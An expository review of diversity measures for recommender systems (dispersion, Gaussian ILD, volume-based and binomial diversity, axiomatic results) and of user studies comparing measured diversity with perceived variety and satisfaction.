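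Mironov and Prokhorenkova give a case where dispersion, the smallest distance between any two items, ranks two lists in the wrong order. A set of 16 points with no duplicates, the closest of them 0.11 apart, ranks above a visibly more varied set in which two points coincide. A milder version of dispersion adds up each item's distance to its nearest neighbour, but it can also misrank lists. Eight different songs that each appear twice score 0, which is lower than the score for fifteen copies of one song plus a slightly different one.

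Both pairs of researchers find that dispersion works better as an objective to maximise than as a measure of diversity, because maximising it pushes the closest items apart. But it can stop working partway through a list. In Ohsaka and Togashi's recommendation test from the previous section, the procedure scored a candidate film's diversity only by how much it changed dispersion. Once dispersion reaches 0, no candidate can change it, and the procedure picks the remaining films by relevance alone. Ohsaka and Togashi think this is why dispersion failed to diversify some users' lists. At λ = 0.2, the standard deviation of ILD across users was 0.051 with dispersion, compared with 0.038 for a rival objective with nearly the same average ILD.

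Maximal marginal relevance doesn't have this problem, because even when two items already in the list are alike, candidates still differ in their distance to the nearest listed item.

### Gaussian ILD

The rival objective was Gaussian ILD, which Ohsaka and Togashi designed themselves. It is an average over pairs, like ILD, but it first converts each distance *d* into

$$\sqrt{2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)}$$

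This is 0 when *d* is 0, rises steeply at first and then levels off just below 1.41. Pushing two songs apart when they are nearly identical therefore raises the score a lot, while pushing them from far apart to very far apart hardly matters. The bandwidth σ sets the distance at which the curve levels off. When σ is very large, the curve is almost straight over the distances that occur, and Gaussian ILD ranks lists as ILD does. When σ is very small, nearly every pair is on the flat part, the closest pair accounts for most of the remaining difference, and the ranking approaches that of dispersion. For the two playlists, the order reverses between σ = 1 and σ = 0.5:

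| σ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.24 |

On the film and magazine data, lists built for Gaussian ILD reached at least 97% of the ILD achieved by greedily selecting items for ILD. They reached between 36% and 93% of the dispersion achieved by greedily selecting for dispersion, in every case more than lists built for ILD did.

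Ohsaka and Togashi warn that Gaussian ILD can't be used to compare different lists. They compute σ separately for each list, as the median distance between its items divided by a number that depends on the list's length. If every distance in a list shrinks to a tenth, σ does too, and the score stays the same. A list of near-copies can therefore score as high as a varied one, and in one of their tests on artificial data, random lists scored highest. A fixed σ would make lists comparable, but the table shows that the choice of σ can decide which list scores highest.

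### Measures based on volume

Another family of measures treats each item as an arrow of length 1 and asks how much space the arrows span. Two arrows span a parallelogram, and three span a box with slanted sides. If *K* is the table of similarities between all the items in a list,

$$\text{volume} = \sqrt{\det K}$$

where det is the determinant, a standard quantity in linear algebra. For two items with similarity *s*, the volume is √(1 − *s*²). This is 1 when they have nothing in common, 0.44 when *s* = 0.9 and 0 when they are identical.

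A determinantal point process is a rule for choosing lists at random in which each list's probability is proportional to this determinant. *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation* (Réda, Rigaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version that also multiplies by the square of each item's relevance score, so a list becomes improbable if it contains a near-copy or a very irrelevant item. A recommender can draw a list from this distribution or look for the most probable one. In one of the paper's tests on MovieLens, drawn lists of three films had a volume of 0.84 and the most probable lists 0.80, but the model predicted that users would like only 1% of the films in the drawn lists, compared with 76% in the most probable lists.

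Each new arrow multiplies the volume by the distance from its tip to the flat space that the earlier arrows span. The arrow for a near-identical item ends close to that space, so it shrinks the volume towards 0. The arrow for an exact copy lies within the space, so the volume becomes 0 and stays 0 whatever is added later. An item that mixes the features of earlier items can have the same effect. With genre labels, the arrow for a comedy western lies in the same plane as the arrows for a comedy and a western, so those three films have a volume of 0 although no two of them have the same labels. A list with more items than features always has a volume of 0, because at least one arrow must lie in the space that the others span.

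Réda and colleagues ran into this problem on MovieLens. They recommended three films at a time to each of four users and computed the volume of the three films with and without the user's history. Across four methods, the volume was between 0.65 and 0.85 for the three films alone and between 0.02 and 0.06 with the history included. The histories alone already had a volume of 0.0 after rounding, so no recommendation could have scored well. Réda and colleagues assume that the cause is films with nearly identical embeddings, such as successive entries in a series. They tried richer embeddings from a different language model, but the histories still had a volume of 0.0. As a possible remedy, they suggest comparing new films with a few representative films from the history.

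Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for instance by removing the sequels and recomputing the volumes. The length of a history may also play a part, because each factor in the product is at most 1, so the volume cannot grow as the user watches more films.

A volume can rise even as items become more alike. In an example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, three items have pairwise similarities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Raising the lowest similarity to 0.3 increases the determinant from 0.278 to 0.312. The third item resembles both items in the least similar pair, so it lies close to the plane they span. As those two become more alike, the third lies further from their plane, which adds more volume than their closeness removes.

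### Binomial diversity

A different approach is to compare the genres in a list with what chance would produce. Vargas, Baltrunas and colleagues (2014), in *Coverage, redundancy and size-awareness in genre diversity for recommender systems*, proposed a measure of this kind called binomial diversity. For each genre *g*, let *X<sub>g</sub>* be the number of items of that genre in a random list of the same length as the real one. The chance that any one item belongs to the genre reflects how common the genre is in general and in the user's own history. The measure is the product of two parts:

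$$\text{Coverage} = \prod_{g \text{ missing}} P(X_g = 0)^{1/G}$$

$$\text{Non-redundancy} = \prod_{g \text{ present}} P(X_g \ge k_g \mid X_g \ge 1)^{1/G_L}$$

Here *k<sub>g</sub>* is the number of items of genre *g* in the real list, *G* is the number of genres in the catalogue and *G<sub>L</sub>* is the number of genres in the real list. Coverage is low if the real list lacks a genre that a random list would probably include. Non-redundancy is low if a genre appears more often than would be likely in a random list.

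Suppose half of all films are dramas and one in twenty is a western. These are the probabilities for a list of four films, before the exponents:

| Feature of the list | Probability |
|---|---|
| No drama | 0.06 |
| No western | 0.81 |
| Two dramas | 0.73 |
| Two westerns | 0.08 |

The penalty is small for leaving out westerns or including a second drama, but large for including a second western. If the list grows to 20 films, the probability that it contains no western falls to 0.36, so the penalty for leaving them out increases. ILD does not adjust for list length in this way.

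Binomial diversity also avoids the all-or-nothing behaviour of dispersion, since one repeated genre lowers the score without reducing it to zero. But the formula uses only genres, so two dramas count the same whether they are different films or two cuts of one film. *User Perceptions of Diversity in Recommender Systems* (Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska, 2024), a user study that covers both binomial diversity and ILD, suggests that people notice large differences in diversification more reliably than small ones.

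### Could any formula do everything?

Some researchers have approached the problem from the other end, by writing down the properties that a good measure should have and checking whether any formula has them all. Gollapudi and Sharma (2009), in *An Axiomatic Approach for Result Diversification*, did this for objectives that combine relevance with distance. They propose eight axioms:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all relevance scores and distances by the same number doesn't change which list is best.
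- Consistency: the best list stays best if its items become more relevant and further apart while everything else becomes less relevant and closer together.
- Richness: any list can be the best one, given suitable relevance scores and distances.
- Stability: the best list of *k* + 1 items contains the best list of *k* items.
- Independence of irrelevant attributes: the score doesn't depend on the relevance of items outside the list or on the distances between them.
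- Monotonicity: adding an item never lowers the score.
- Strength of relevance: the objective can't ignore relevance.
- Strength of similarity: the objective can't ignore distance.

They prove that no objective satisfies all eight axioms. An objective that adds up relevance and pairwise distances satisfies every axiom except stability. When λ is at its maximum, this objective ranks lists of a given length as ILD does. They report that an objective based on the lowest relevance and the smallest distance fails both stability and consistency. It appears to fail monotonicity too, because an extra item can lower a minimum but never raise it.

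Stability matters for a feed that loads more items as the user scrolls, because it can't remove items it has already shown. On the line of songs, the three-song list with the highest dispersion is 0, 1/2 and 1, but the best four-song list is 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which leaves out the song at 1/2. Greedy re-ranking is stable because it never removes an item, but it can't always reach the best list.

The theorem warrants caution for two reasons. One step of the printed proof cites the consistency axiom to increase the distances between an item outside the best list and the items in it, but the axiom as written only allows those distances to decrease. Gollapudi and Sharma also leave open whether the theorem holds when the distance is a metric, as most distances used in practice are. One requirement of a metric is that the distance between two items is never greater than the sum of their distances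 to a third.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova ask for less, leaving relevance out, comparing only lists of the same length and requiring three properties. Increasing any distance must raise the score (monotonicity), replacing a duplicate with any non-duplicate must raise it (uniqueness), and small changes in distance must not make it jump (continuity). None of the existing measures they reviewed has all three. ILD fails uniqueness, since replacing one of the ballads at position 0 with a song at 1/3 lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.61. Dispersion fails monotonicity, because only the closest pair affects it.

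They then construct two measures that do have all three properties, so the requirements don't contradict each other. Both measures are NP-hard to compute, so no known method computes them quickly for every large input. Researchers don't yet know whether a practical measure can have all three properties.

### Labels as a weak point

Even a perfect formula would depend on its input distances, which often come from hand-entered labels. Coarse labels cause two opposite errors. Under the genre distance, two very different comedies can be at distance 0, so dispersion counts them as duplicates and an optimiser may drop a film that would have added variety. A list that covers every genre can also consist of films that are alike in all the ways the labels leave out, such as mood, period or director.

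Missing labels make items look more different than they are. Suppose two nearly identical films are both crime dramas, but one is labelled only "crime" and the other only "drama". They share no label, so the distance between them is 1. A film with no labels is at distance 1 from every labelled film, so a search for high ILD will tend to pick it regardless of its content.

Suppliers could create the same effect on purpose. In the first section's re-ranking example, a cooking clip beats a second football clip by 0.72 to 0.63 at λ = 0.3. If the creator of the second football clip labels it "travel", its distance from the first football clip becomes 1 and its score rises to 0.93. It then takes the cooking clip's place, so the user sees two football clips while the platform records an ILD of 1.

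This argument is based on incentives rather than a known case. It is strongest where suppliers choose their own labels and the platform weights diversity heavily. The creator also takes a risk, because a relevance model that uses the same labels may lower the clip's score for football fans.

Suppliers can also crowd a list without false labels by offering many versions of one thing. Gollapudi and Sharma note that when a product search ranks by popularity, one brand can fill the results with items whose descriptions differ only slightly. In their example, the top ten results for "cd player" included seven Sony products and only four brands. Re-ranking with a distance based on product categories cut the Sony products to four and raised the number of brands to seven. This worked because their distance treated players from the same company as more similar than players from different companies.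 With a distance based on model numbers, the original ten would have scored as perfectly varied.

A platform can compute distances from user behaviour instead of relying on suppliers' labels, but copies can still appear different. In Ohsaka and Togashi's method, an item that nobody has interacted with yet has a vector of zeros. A new upload of a popular clip would therefore start some distance from the original and move closer only as the same people watched both.

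## Measured diversity and the variety people perceive

A diversity score can rise without anyone noticing more variety. This can happen even in a list with no filler or near-copies, if the items differ in ways that people can't see or don't care about. To find out how often it happens, researchers show people lists and ask how varied they look. The answers measure perceived diversity. *Effects of the Placement of Diverse Items in Recommendation Lists* (Ge, Jannach and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes this from "inherent" diversity, which a formula computes from the items alone.

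Some reasons for wanting variety don't depend on perception. A small seller benefits from exposure whether or not shoppers notice a wider range. But a viewer who wants variety gains little from two thrillers that have different audiences but look alike on the screen.

### What a valid proxy has to do

ILD can serve as a proxy for perceived diversity only if, when two lists differ in ILD, most people call the higher-scoring one more varied. This should hold for the differences that the system actually produces. A score that separates a list of Batman films from a mixed list is of little use if every real list falls somewhere in between. People's judgements should also match ILD when the two lists are equally relevant, because otherwise people may be reacting to relevance. Finally, the match has to hold under optimisation, since a re-ranking step will search for the lists with the highest scores.

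In *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations*, Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2022) complain that most researchers who publish on diversity don't test their similarity function on people, and perhaps choose it only because the data for it are available.

### Four studies of films and recipes

Jesse and colleagues ran four studies with crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Of the 791 people who finished, 531 passed the attention checks. Each participant saw three lists of seven films or seven recipes. For each list, they rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the items were diverse, that they offered a rich variety, and that they were similar to each other.

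Most of the lists came from a working recommender. The researchers generated recommendations for ten random users of a public dataset and computed the intra-list similarity (ILS) of each list. They kept the lists with the lowest and highest ILS and the one closest to the midpoint. Two studies computed similarity from behaviour, comparing item vectors that a model had learned from ratings. The other two used content, measuring the overlap in genre labels for films and comparing statistical summaries of the ingredients and cooking instructions for recipes.

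The table gives the average agreement that a list was diverse.

| Items and similarity | Participants | Low ILS | Medium ILS | High ILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, behaviour | 223 | 4.05 | 4.12 | 3.17 |
| Recipes, behaviour | 195 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |
| Films, genres | 55 | 4.09 | 4.11 | 3.82 |
| Recipes, ingredients and instructions | 58 | 4.02 | 4.03 | 3.46 |

Behaviour-based similarity matched the diversity people perceived only for films, and content-based similarity only for recipes. In these two cases, shown in the first and last rows, people rated the high-ILS list as significantly less diverse than the other two. In the middle rows, the differences between the three lists were not statistically significant.

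The behaviour-based film study also included a list of Batman films, a list of similar popular films, and reordered versions of two lists. Across all nine lists, ILS had a rank correlation of −0.39 with people's diversity ratings and 0.44 with their similarity ratings, so it accounts for 15% to 20% of the variation in how people ranked the lists. The Batman list probably raises that figure a good deal, since it had the highest ILS (0.51) and by far the lowest diversity rating (2.37). The correlation may well be weaker over the narrower range of lists that a recommender normally produces.

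The behaviour-based recipe study had its own extreme list of seven muffin recipes. People easily saw that it was repetitive and rated its diversity 2.37, almost two points below the high-ILS list. But its ILS was only slightly higher, at 0.46 or 0.48 (the paper gives both), compared with 0.44 for the high-ILS list. The list with the lowest ILS, a selection of popular recipes at 0.35, got a lower diversity rating than any of the three lists in the table, although that difference was not significant. Patterns of use may be a poor guide to what a dish is, because the same people cook fish and bake biscuits.

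People did not rate the low-ILS list as significantly more diverse than the medium one in any of the four studies. In the first film study, lowering ILS from 0.46 to 0.41 raised the diversity rating by almost a full point, but a nearly equal step from 0.41 to 0.37 did not raise it at all. A platform that made the second change could truthfully report an improvement in measured diversity that its users would not notice.

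That conclusion needs some caution, because each study used only one list for each level of ILS. If the medium list happened to look varied for a reason that ILS doesn't capture, the result would be the same. This is less likely because the pattern recurs with different lists in the last row.

### Why a genre metric failed when people name genre

After rating the lists, participants explained in their own words how they had judged diversity. In the film studies, genre was the most common criterion, with 28% of the coded answers, followed by plot with 15% and theme with 9%. Participants also put genre first and plot second when they ranked a fixed set of criteria. Yet the metric that used genre alone did not track their ratings.

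The gap between the medium and high lists was 0.29 points with genres and 0.95 with behaviour, which suggests that the genre metric was weaker. Only 55 people took part, but that was enough to detect a large effect, since the recipe study found a clear difference with 58. The study could have missed a smaller effect, as the ratings did lean in the expected direction.

Another possibility is that people mean more by "genre" than the labels cover. Jesse and colleagues counted answers about a film's topic as answers about genre, and a topic such as space travel may have no label of its own. Participants also mentioned target audience, visual style and mood, none of which appears in a list of genres. The researchers suggest combining genre with other features, especially plot summaries.

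People may also be wrong about what drives their judgments. Jesse and colleagues cite a study by Trattner and Jannach in which participants called the photograph of a dish very decisive, but similarity between photographs matched their similarity judgments less closely than that answer implied. Asking users which features matter is a reasonable way to start designing a metric, but the metric still needs to be tested against their judgments of actual lists.

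A feature that works for one catalogue can fail for another. Dokoupil and colleagues compared several metrics with people's judgments of how much more diverse one list was than another. ILD computed from descriptive tags correlated with those judgments at 0.38 for books and −0.16 for films. They had not used tags to build any of the lists, so this doesn't fully test a tag-based system, but the negative correlation is still a poor sign. Jesse and colleagues report that Starke and others found that similarity functions predicted people's perceptions much less well for news than for films or recipes. The best function for news used the full text of the articles.

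A metric can also miss real variety. *FedFlex* (2025), a small field test of recommendations for Netflix series, applied maximal marginal relevance to the output of two recommenders. ILD rose slightly for one recommender and stayed level for the other, even though the re-ranked lists consistently introduced genres new to the user. The researchers observed this in the lists, so it doesn't show that users perceived more variety. But a team that looked only at ILD could have concluded that the re-ranking had done almost nothing.

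### Does the order of the items matter?

Ge and colleagues tested whether the position of unusual items, which ILD does not account for, affects perceived diversity. They asked 52 students and researchers in computer science to rate four lists of twelve films. Three of the lists each had a main genre and four films from outside it, and the fourth had films from only one genre. The team then ranked each person's four ratings from 1 (least diverse) to 4 (most diverse) and averaged the ranks.

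| Position of the four outsiders | Main genre | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Together at the bottom | Action | 3.13 |
| Every third place | Comedy | 2.64 |
| No outsiders | Animation | 2.56 |
| Together in the middle | Romance | 1.68 |

The list with a block of outsiders in the middle ranked significantly below the list with none. Ge and colleagues suggest that some people may have stopped reading at the block, and so saw less of that list than of the others. Spreading the outsiders through the list made no detectable difference compared with leaving them out, though it would have raised any genre-based ILD.

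But as the table shows, every placement had a different main genre, so the experiment can't separate the effect of placement from the effect of genre. Animated films may look varied to begin with, and romances may look alike. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and propose using a single genre in future.

Jesse and colleagues avoided this problem by reordering the same seven items, putting similar items next to each other in one version and dissimilar items next to each other in another. For the medium-ILS films, the diversity ratings were 4.14 and 3.94, against 4.12 for the original order, and none of the differences was significant. They also found no effect for recipes, but their printed table gives identical ratings for reordered lists that contain different recipes, so at least some of those figures must be wrong.

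The film result is the better evidence of the two. It suggests that order matters little in a short list that people take in as a whole, but it doesn't rule out an effect in longer lists. Ge and colleagues used twelve films instead of seven, and the outlying films in their lists differed more sharply from the rest. Neither experiment used a scrolling feed, where a person may never reach the varied part.

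Jesse and colleagues also tested whether people judge a list's similarity by its two least similar items. They asked participants to rate how similar those two items were, and all eight such pairs got lower ratings than the lists they came from. *Avatar* and a Harry Potter film, for example, scored 2.70, while the list that contained them scored 2.84. If people looked only at the most different items, the pair and the list should have scored about the same. The lower ratings give some support to measures that include every pair, as ILS does, although the difference in that example is small.

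### How much diversification people notice

In the studies so far, everyone saw lists from the same fixed set. Dokoupil and colleagues instead built lists for each person. Their 216 valid participants, 111 for films and 105 for books, first chose at least five titles they had liked. They then judged three lists at a time, shown side by side, with eight recommendations in each.

In the first task, the three lists came from the same re-ranking procedure and trade-off weight, λ = 0.1, but used different diversity metrics. The researchers converted relevance and gains in diversity into percentiles to make the weight comparable across metrics. Participants clicked on the list they found most diverse.

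| Metric used to build the list | Times chosen as most diverse |
|---|---|
| Binomial diversity of genres | 101 |
| ILD of plot summaries | 72 |
| ILD of user ratings | 43 |

All the pairwise differences were significant, so even a small λ produces visible differences between metrics. The genre metric did well here, unlike in the study by Jesse and colleagues. The two results are compatible because this study used a different formula, showed participants lists that suited their tastes, and let them compare the lists directly.

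The second task tested whether people notice more diversity when λ increases. Each participant saw lists built with one of the three metrics, with λ set to one of nine values between 0 and 1. They dragged each list to a position on a scale from least to most diverse. The correlation between λ and position was 0.25. For lists on the same screen, the correlation between differences in λ and differences in position was 0.30. In 62% of pairs, participants placed the list with the higher λ nearer the most diverse end.

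Guessing would give 50%. If people recognised the more diversified list in a share *q* of the pairs and guessed in the rest, then

$$q + \frac{1-q}{2} = 0.62$$

and *q* is 0.24. The result is what one would see if people noticed the difference in about a quarter of the pairs and tossed a coin for the others.

Agreement depended on the two lists' values of λ. Dokoupil and colleagues grouped the nine settings into low (0 to 0.1), middle (0.25 to 0.75) and high (0.9 to 1).

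| Pair of lists | Agreement with λ |
|---|---|
| Both low | 64% |
| Both middle | 50% |
| Both high | 59% |
| Low and middle | 66% |
| Middle and high | 61% |
| Low and high | 70% |

Tripling λ from 0.25 to 0.75 made no difference that people could reliably see. The other metrics that the researchers computed for the same lists suggest why. Up to λ ≈ 0.1, raising one metric also raised most of the others. Beyond that, the metric in the objective kept rising while most of the others levelled off or fell. Someone who judges variety by plot sees little change when the optimiser is adding variety only in rating patterns. This gap between measured and perceived diversity appeared even though, for two of the three metrics, relevance had hardly fallen by λ = 0.75.

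People had most often called the genre-based lists the most diverse, but these lists had the weakest correlation between λ and perceived diversity, at 0.21, compared with 0.36 for ratings and 0.32 for plots. A plausible reason is that genre differences are easy to see but soon run out. The book data had only one genre per title, so a list of eight books can quickly reach eight genres, after which raising λ cannot add more. For books the correlation was only 0.15. A metric can therefore help produce lists that look varied but still be a poor measure of how varied people find them.

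A majority vote of six diversity metrics and inverse relevance predicted 61% of people's pairwise choices, no better than the best single predictor. When all seven predictors agreed, they matched people's choices in 72% of cases.

Part of the shortfall may come from disagreement between people, which no formula could remove. Because the lists were personal, the experiment doesn't show how often two people would agree about the same pair. A study by Colucci and others, which Jesse and colleagues describe, gives a hint. Participants judged whether two films were similar, and were unanimous for 62% of the pairs. The best of three algorithms had a precision of only 0.55, so people saw little more than half of the pairs it classed as similar that way. For pairs of films, at least, people agreed with one another much better than the algorithms matched their judgments.

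### Irrelevance mistaken for variety

Dokoupil and colleagues tested predicted relevance as a predictor alongside diversity metrics. In the first task, they compared the list each person chose with the two lists that person rejected. The chosen list had the lower predicted relevance in 61% of comparisons. The best diversity metric, an ILD of genres, also reached 61%, and binomial diversity reached 60%. The researchers call this "somewhat worrying" and suggest that, when diversification is slight, people may partly confuse lower relevance with greater diversity.

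If they are right, a survey is a poor check on a diversity metric. Suppose a re-ranking step has put the toddlers' cartoon from the earlier example into users' lists, and the platform asks users whether their recommendations have become more varied. Those who took the irrelevant cartoon as a sign of variety would say yes. The platform would conclude that the metric was valid because the survey results matched it, even though filler had raised both scores. The match would look most convincing for the metrics that admit the most filler.

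The evidence doesn't yet establish that people make this mistake. Relevance doesn't explain why the genre-based lists won the first task, because the three methods produced lists with almost the same average relevance. On a scale that ends at 1, the averages were 0.9989 for genres, 0.9989 for plots and 0.9991 for ratings, and none of the differences was significant. Because the listed items were all very relevant, we can learn little from the experiment about how people react to something like the cartoon.

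People could also judge variety accurately and still usually choose the less relevant list as the more varied one. Re-ranking gives up relevance to gain diversity, so the list furthest from the user's top recommendations tends to have both the lowest relevance and the most variety. Lower relevance would then predict people's choices because it reflects every kind of diversification at once, including kinds that a single metric leaves out.

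The results of the second task don't show which of the two explanations is right. Lower relevance again predicted which of two lists people placed higher in 61% of cases, as well as any diversity metric did. But its correlation with how far apart they placed the lists was only 0.21, compared with 0.33 for binomial diversity. If people were mainly noticing irrelevance, the size of the drop in relevance should correlate more strongly with that distance.

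Dokoupil and colleagues call for a dedicated study, which would need to vary relevance and diversity separately. Researchers could show people two lists with the same spread of genres and plots, one of films that suit them and one of films that don't, and ask which is more diverse. If people reliably chose the list of unsuitable films, that would show they confuse poor relevance with diversity.

*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Koutroumpas, Segura and colleagues, 2025) provides some related evidence from shopping. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 21 participants as each completed 120 trials. In each trial, a participant read a search query, saw one to three products that matched it exactly, and then rated a recommended product for relevance, diversity and likelihood of purchase. The recommendation was another exact match, a substitute, a complement or something irrelevant, such as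 socks for someone who had searched for a telescope. Ratings of relevance and diversity correlated negatively, with exact matches rated the most relevant and least diverse, and irrelevant products the reverse.

This shows that people are willing to call an irrelevant product diverse. They may be right to do so, because socks are very different from the telescopes that came before them. Participants rated one product at a time, so it is unclear how their ratings would carry over to a whole list.

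### What people mean by "diverse"

Before seeing any lists, participants in the study by Dokoupil and colleagues chose the statement that best described what diverse recommendations meant to them. For 59%, it was a selection of very different items, which is roughly what ILD measures. For 33%, it was items very different from those they had already consumed. The remaining 8% gave another answer.

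This third of the participants used "diversity" to mean something closer to novelty. By their definition, a list of eight war films is very diverse for someone who has watched only romantic comedies, although the list's ILD by genre is 0.

This definition could also explain the apparent confusion about relevance. Predicted relevance tends to be low for items unlike a user's past choices, so a person who defines diversity this way would be correct to call the less relevant list more diverse. Dokoupil and colleagues compared this third of the participants with the rest. Those participants chose the plot-based lists somewhat more often, but not significantly so, and showed no other notable difference. With only about 70 people in the group, the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

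The survey question "How diverse are your recommendations?" therefore mixes answers to at least two questions. Defining diversity for respondents would help, but the definition may change what they perceive. Jesse and colleagues cite a music study by Downie and others in which the definition of similarity given to participants influenced their judgments.

How well diversity metrics match people's perceptions can also depend on who is surveyed. Jesse and colleagues report that Porcaro and others found a particularly good match for electronic music among listeners aged 18 to 35 from Western, educated societies. In their own studies of films and recipes, Jesse and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women, and no correlation between perceived diversity and how many of the items a participant already knew.

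Personality may influence how much diversity people perceive. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations*, gave each of 100 people a list of twelve films, six from genres the person liked and six from other genres. One group discussed the films with a single chatbot and the other with three chatbots with different personas. Everyone's list had the same mix, but more conscientious participants perceived more diversity and more extraverted ones perceived less. The researchers tested many characteristics against several outcomes, so one of these associations could be due to chance.

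The three chatbots significantly raised perceived novelty and the measured diversity of people's choices, but Zhou and colleagues report no significant overall increase in perceived diversity. This fits the design, since the chatbots changed only the explanations, not the films. A platform could therefore record more varied choices even if its users don't find the list itself any more varied.

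## Whether a more varied feed is a better one

People can notice that a feed has become more varied and still like it less. Whether it has become better depends on what "better" means, and researchers and platforms use at least four meanings:

- Predicted relevance: the system's own estimate, which researchers can check against choices the user has already made.
- Immediate engagement: what the user does in the session, such as clicking, watching or sharing.
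- Stated satisfaction: how good users say the recommendations are when someone asks them.
- Long-term use or benefit: whether users keep coming back over weeks or months, and whether they are better off for it.

Users' returning to a feed doesn't prove that they are better off. Castells and Jannach count customer retention, like sales, as a benefit to the recommender's provider, while the user is supposed to get relief from information overload.

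Published tests sometimes conflate these meanings. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a seven-day test on a short-video platform and lists retention, time in the app, videos viewed, likes, follows and comments as "user satisfaction metrics", although none of them records what users said about their satisfaction. The label did no harm in that test because all the metrics rose, but it would have mattered if some had risen and others had fallen, which can easily happen when a system adds variety.

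### The BookCrossing study

*Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification* (Ziegler, McNee and colleagues, 2005) introduced intra-list similarity (ILS) and compared predicted relevance with stated satisfaction on BookCrossing, a website whose members exchange books.

Ziegler and colleagues diversified the output of two recommenders. User-based collaborative filtering recommends books liked by people whose ratings resemble the reader's. Item-based collaborative filtering recommends books that the same people rated much as they rated the books the reader liked. The researchers suspected that item-based lists were more repetitive. Amazon, which used that method, was recommending only Heinlein to one of the researchers and only Tolkien to another.

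Their procedure builds a list of ten books:

1. Take the recommender's best 50 books and put the top one in the list.
2. Rank the remaining candidates by relevance.
3. Rank them again by how much their topics differ from those of the books already in the list.
4. Add the book with the lowest value of (1 − λ) × relevance rank + λ × difference rank, and repeat from step 2 until the list is full.

Suppose one candidate ranks 2nd for relevance and 40th for difference, and another ranks 20th and 5th. At λ = 0.3 the first has the lower total (13.4 to 15.5), but at λ = 0.4 the second does (14 to 17.2). Because the procedure uses ranks, the scale of the relevance scores doesn't affect the totals, as it would in a weighted sum of scores. But ranks don't show how much worse one book is than another, so the 50th candidate could be nearly as good as the first or much worse.

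To test the procedure on past data, Ziegler and colleagues hid a quarter of each member's ratings and counted how many of the hidden books were recommended. Without diversification, about one in 27 books from each recommender was a hidden one. Diversification reduced these hits for both recommenders, and more for the item-based one. The loss was slight at first and steepest between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.4. An engineer with only these results would have kept λ below 0.2.

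The researchers then invited members to judge their own recommendations, and 2,125 did so. Each person saw one list, built by one of the two recommenders at one of six values of λ (0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), so about 177 people judged each combination. They rated the individual books, how broad a range of their reading interests the list covered, and the list as a whole.

| As λ rises | Item-based lists | User-based lists |
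|---|---|---|
| Average rating of single books | Falls overall, but not between 0.3 and 0.5 | Falls |
| Range of interests covered | Jumps by 0.3, then stays level | Rises steadily |
| Satisfaction with the whole list | Rises to a peak at 0.4, then falls | No significant change |

With the item-based recommender, people were less satisfied at λ = 0.9 than with no diversification. With the user-based one, satisfaction was slightly higher than without diversification at 0.3, lower from 0.4 to 0.7, and slightly higher again at 0.9, but none of these differences was significant. Without diversification, people were a little more satisfied with the user-based lists, but at λ = 0.3 and 0.4 they were more satisfied with the item-based ones.

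Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.4, the item-based recommender got worse at predicting what people had read, but people liked its lists more. The lists changed little, with no more than three of the ten books, on average, differing from the original recommendations.

The evidence for this well-known peak is limited. The differences between the three averages that define it (at 0, 0.4 and 0.9) are significant only at the 10% level, while most researchers require 5%. The peak also appeared for only one of the two recommenders, and the differences were small, with all the averages between 3 and 3.6 on a five-point scale.

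The ratings of single books are also flawed, because the scale ran from 1 to 4 for interest but counted "already read" as 5. A list of books the reader had already read would therefore have scored higher than a list of unread books they badly wanted. If diversified lists contained fewer books that readers had already read, that could account for part of the fall.

Ziegler and colleagues also checked how well the other two answers predicted satisfaction with the whole list. Together they explained about 30% of its variation, and the range of interests covered was the better predictor. But the question was about the reader's *own* interests, so a book on a subject they didn't care about presumably added nothing. The result supports variety among things people want, but doesn't show that a higher ILD makes a list better. ILD would also have included some odd differences, because Amazon's topic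 catalogue grouped authors by initial. Two science fiction writers whose names began with G counted as more similar than two whose names began with different letters, although Ziegler and colleagues think this had little effect.

### The same list every week

A feed can also be repetitive because it shows the same varied list on every visit. ILD can't detect this, because its value is the same each time.

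In *Temporal Diversity in Recommender Systems*, Lathia, Hailes and colleagues (2010) ran three versions of a survey that simulated five weekly visits to a film recommender. On each visit, people rated ten recommendations from one to five stars. Before the next visit, they looked at thirty DVD covers meant to distract them.

| Recommendations | Surveys completed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The same ten box-office hits every week | 41 | 2.9 in week 1, falling to 2.3 in week 5 |
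| Box-office hits, with about seven replaced each week | 34 | 3.11 across the five weeks |
| Random films | 29 | Never above 2.34 |

Ratings of the fixed list fell by 0.6 stars although the films had not changed. Lathia and colleagues conclude that people were rating their impression of the system as well as the films. Some respondents commented that the algorithm was "not working".

The researchers measure temporal diversity as the share of items in a list that were not in the previous one. The share was 0 for the fixed list, about 0.7 for the changing hits and close to 1 for the random films. The random films scored highest on this measure too, yet people disliked them from the start. Temporal diversity, like ILD, therefore does not measure relevance.

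The survey probably overstates how fast people tire of a fixed list, because seeing the same ten films five times in one sitting is more irritating than seeing them once a week. But real recommenders may repeat items often. When Lathia and colleagues simulated 249 weekly updates of three algorithms on Netflix ratings, average temporal diversity never rose above about 0.4.

At the end of the survey, 95% of respondents said it was important to get new recommendations, and 74% said it was important that recommendations match their taste. Their low ratings for the random films suggest that they wanted both.

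### Comparing different algorithms

Researchers can also compare unmodified algorithms to see whether people prefer the ones whose lists they find more varied. Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues (2014), in *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms*, asked people to compare film lists from three common algorithms. People were more satisfied with lists they found more diverse and less satisfied with lists they found more novel, and their satisfaction predicted which algorithm they chose for future use. If a platform adds unfamiliar films to increase variety, the added diversity might therefore raise satisfaction while the added novelty lowers it.

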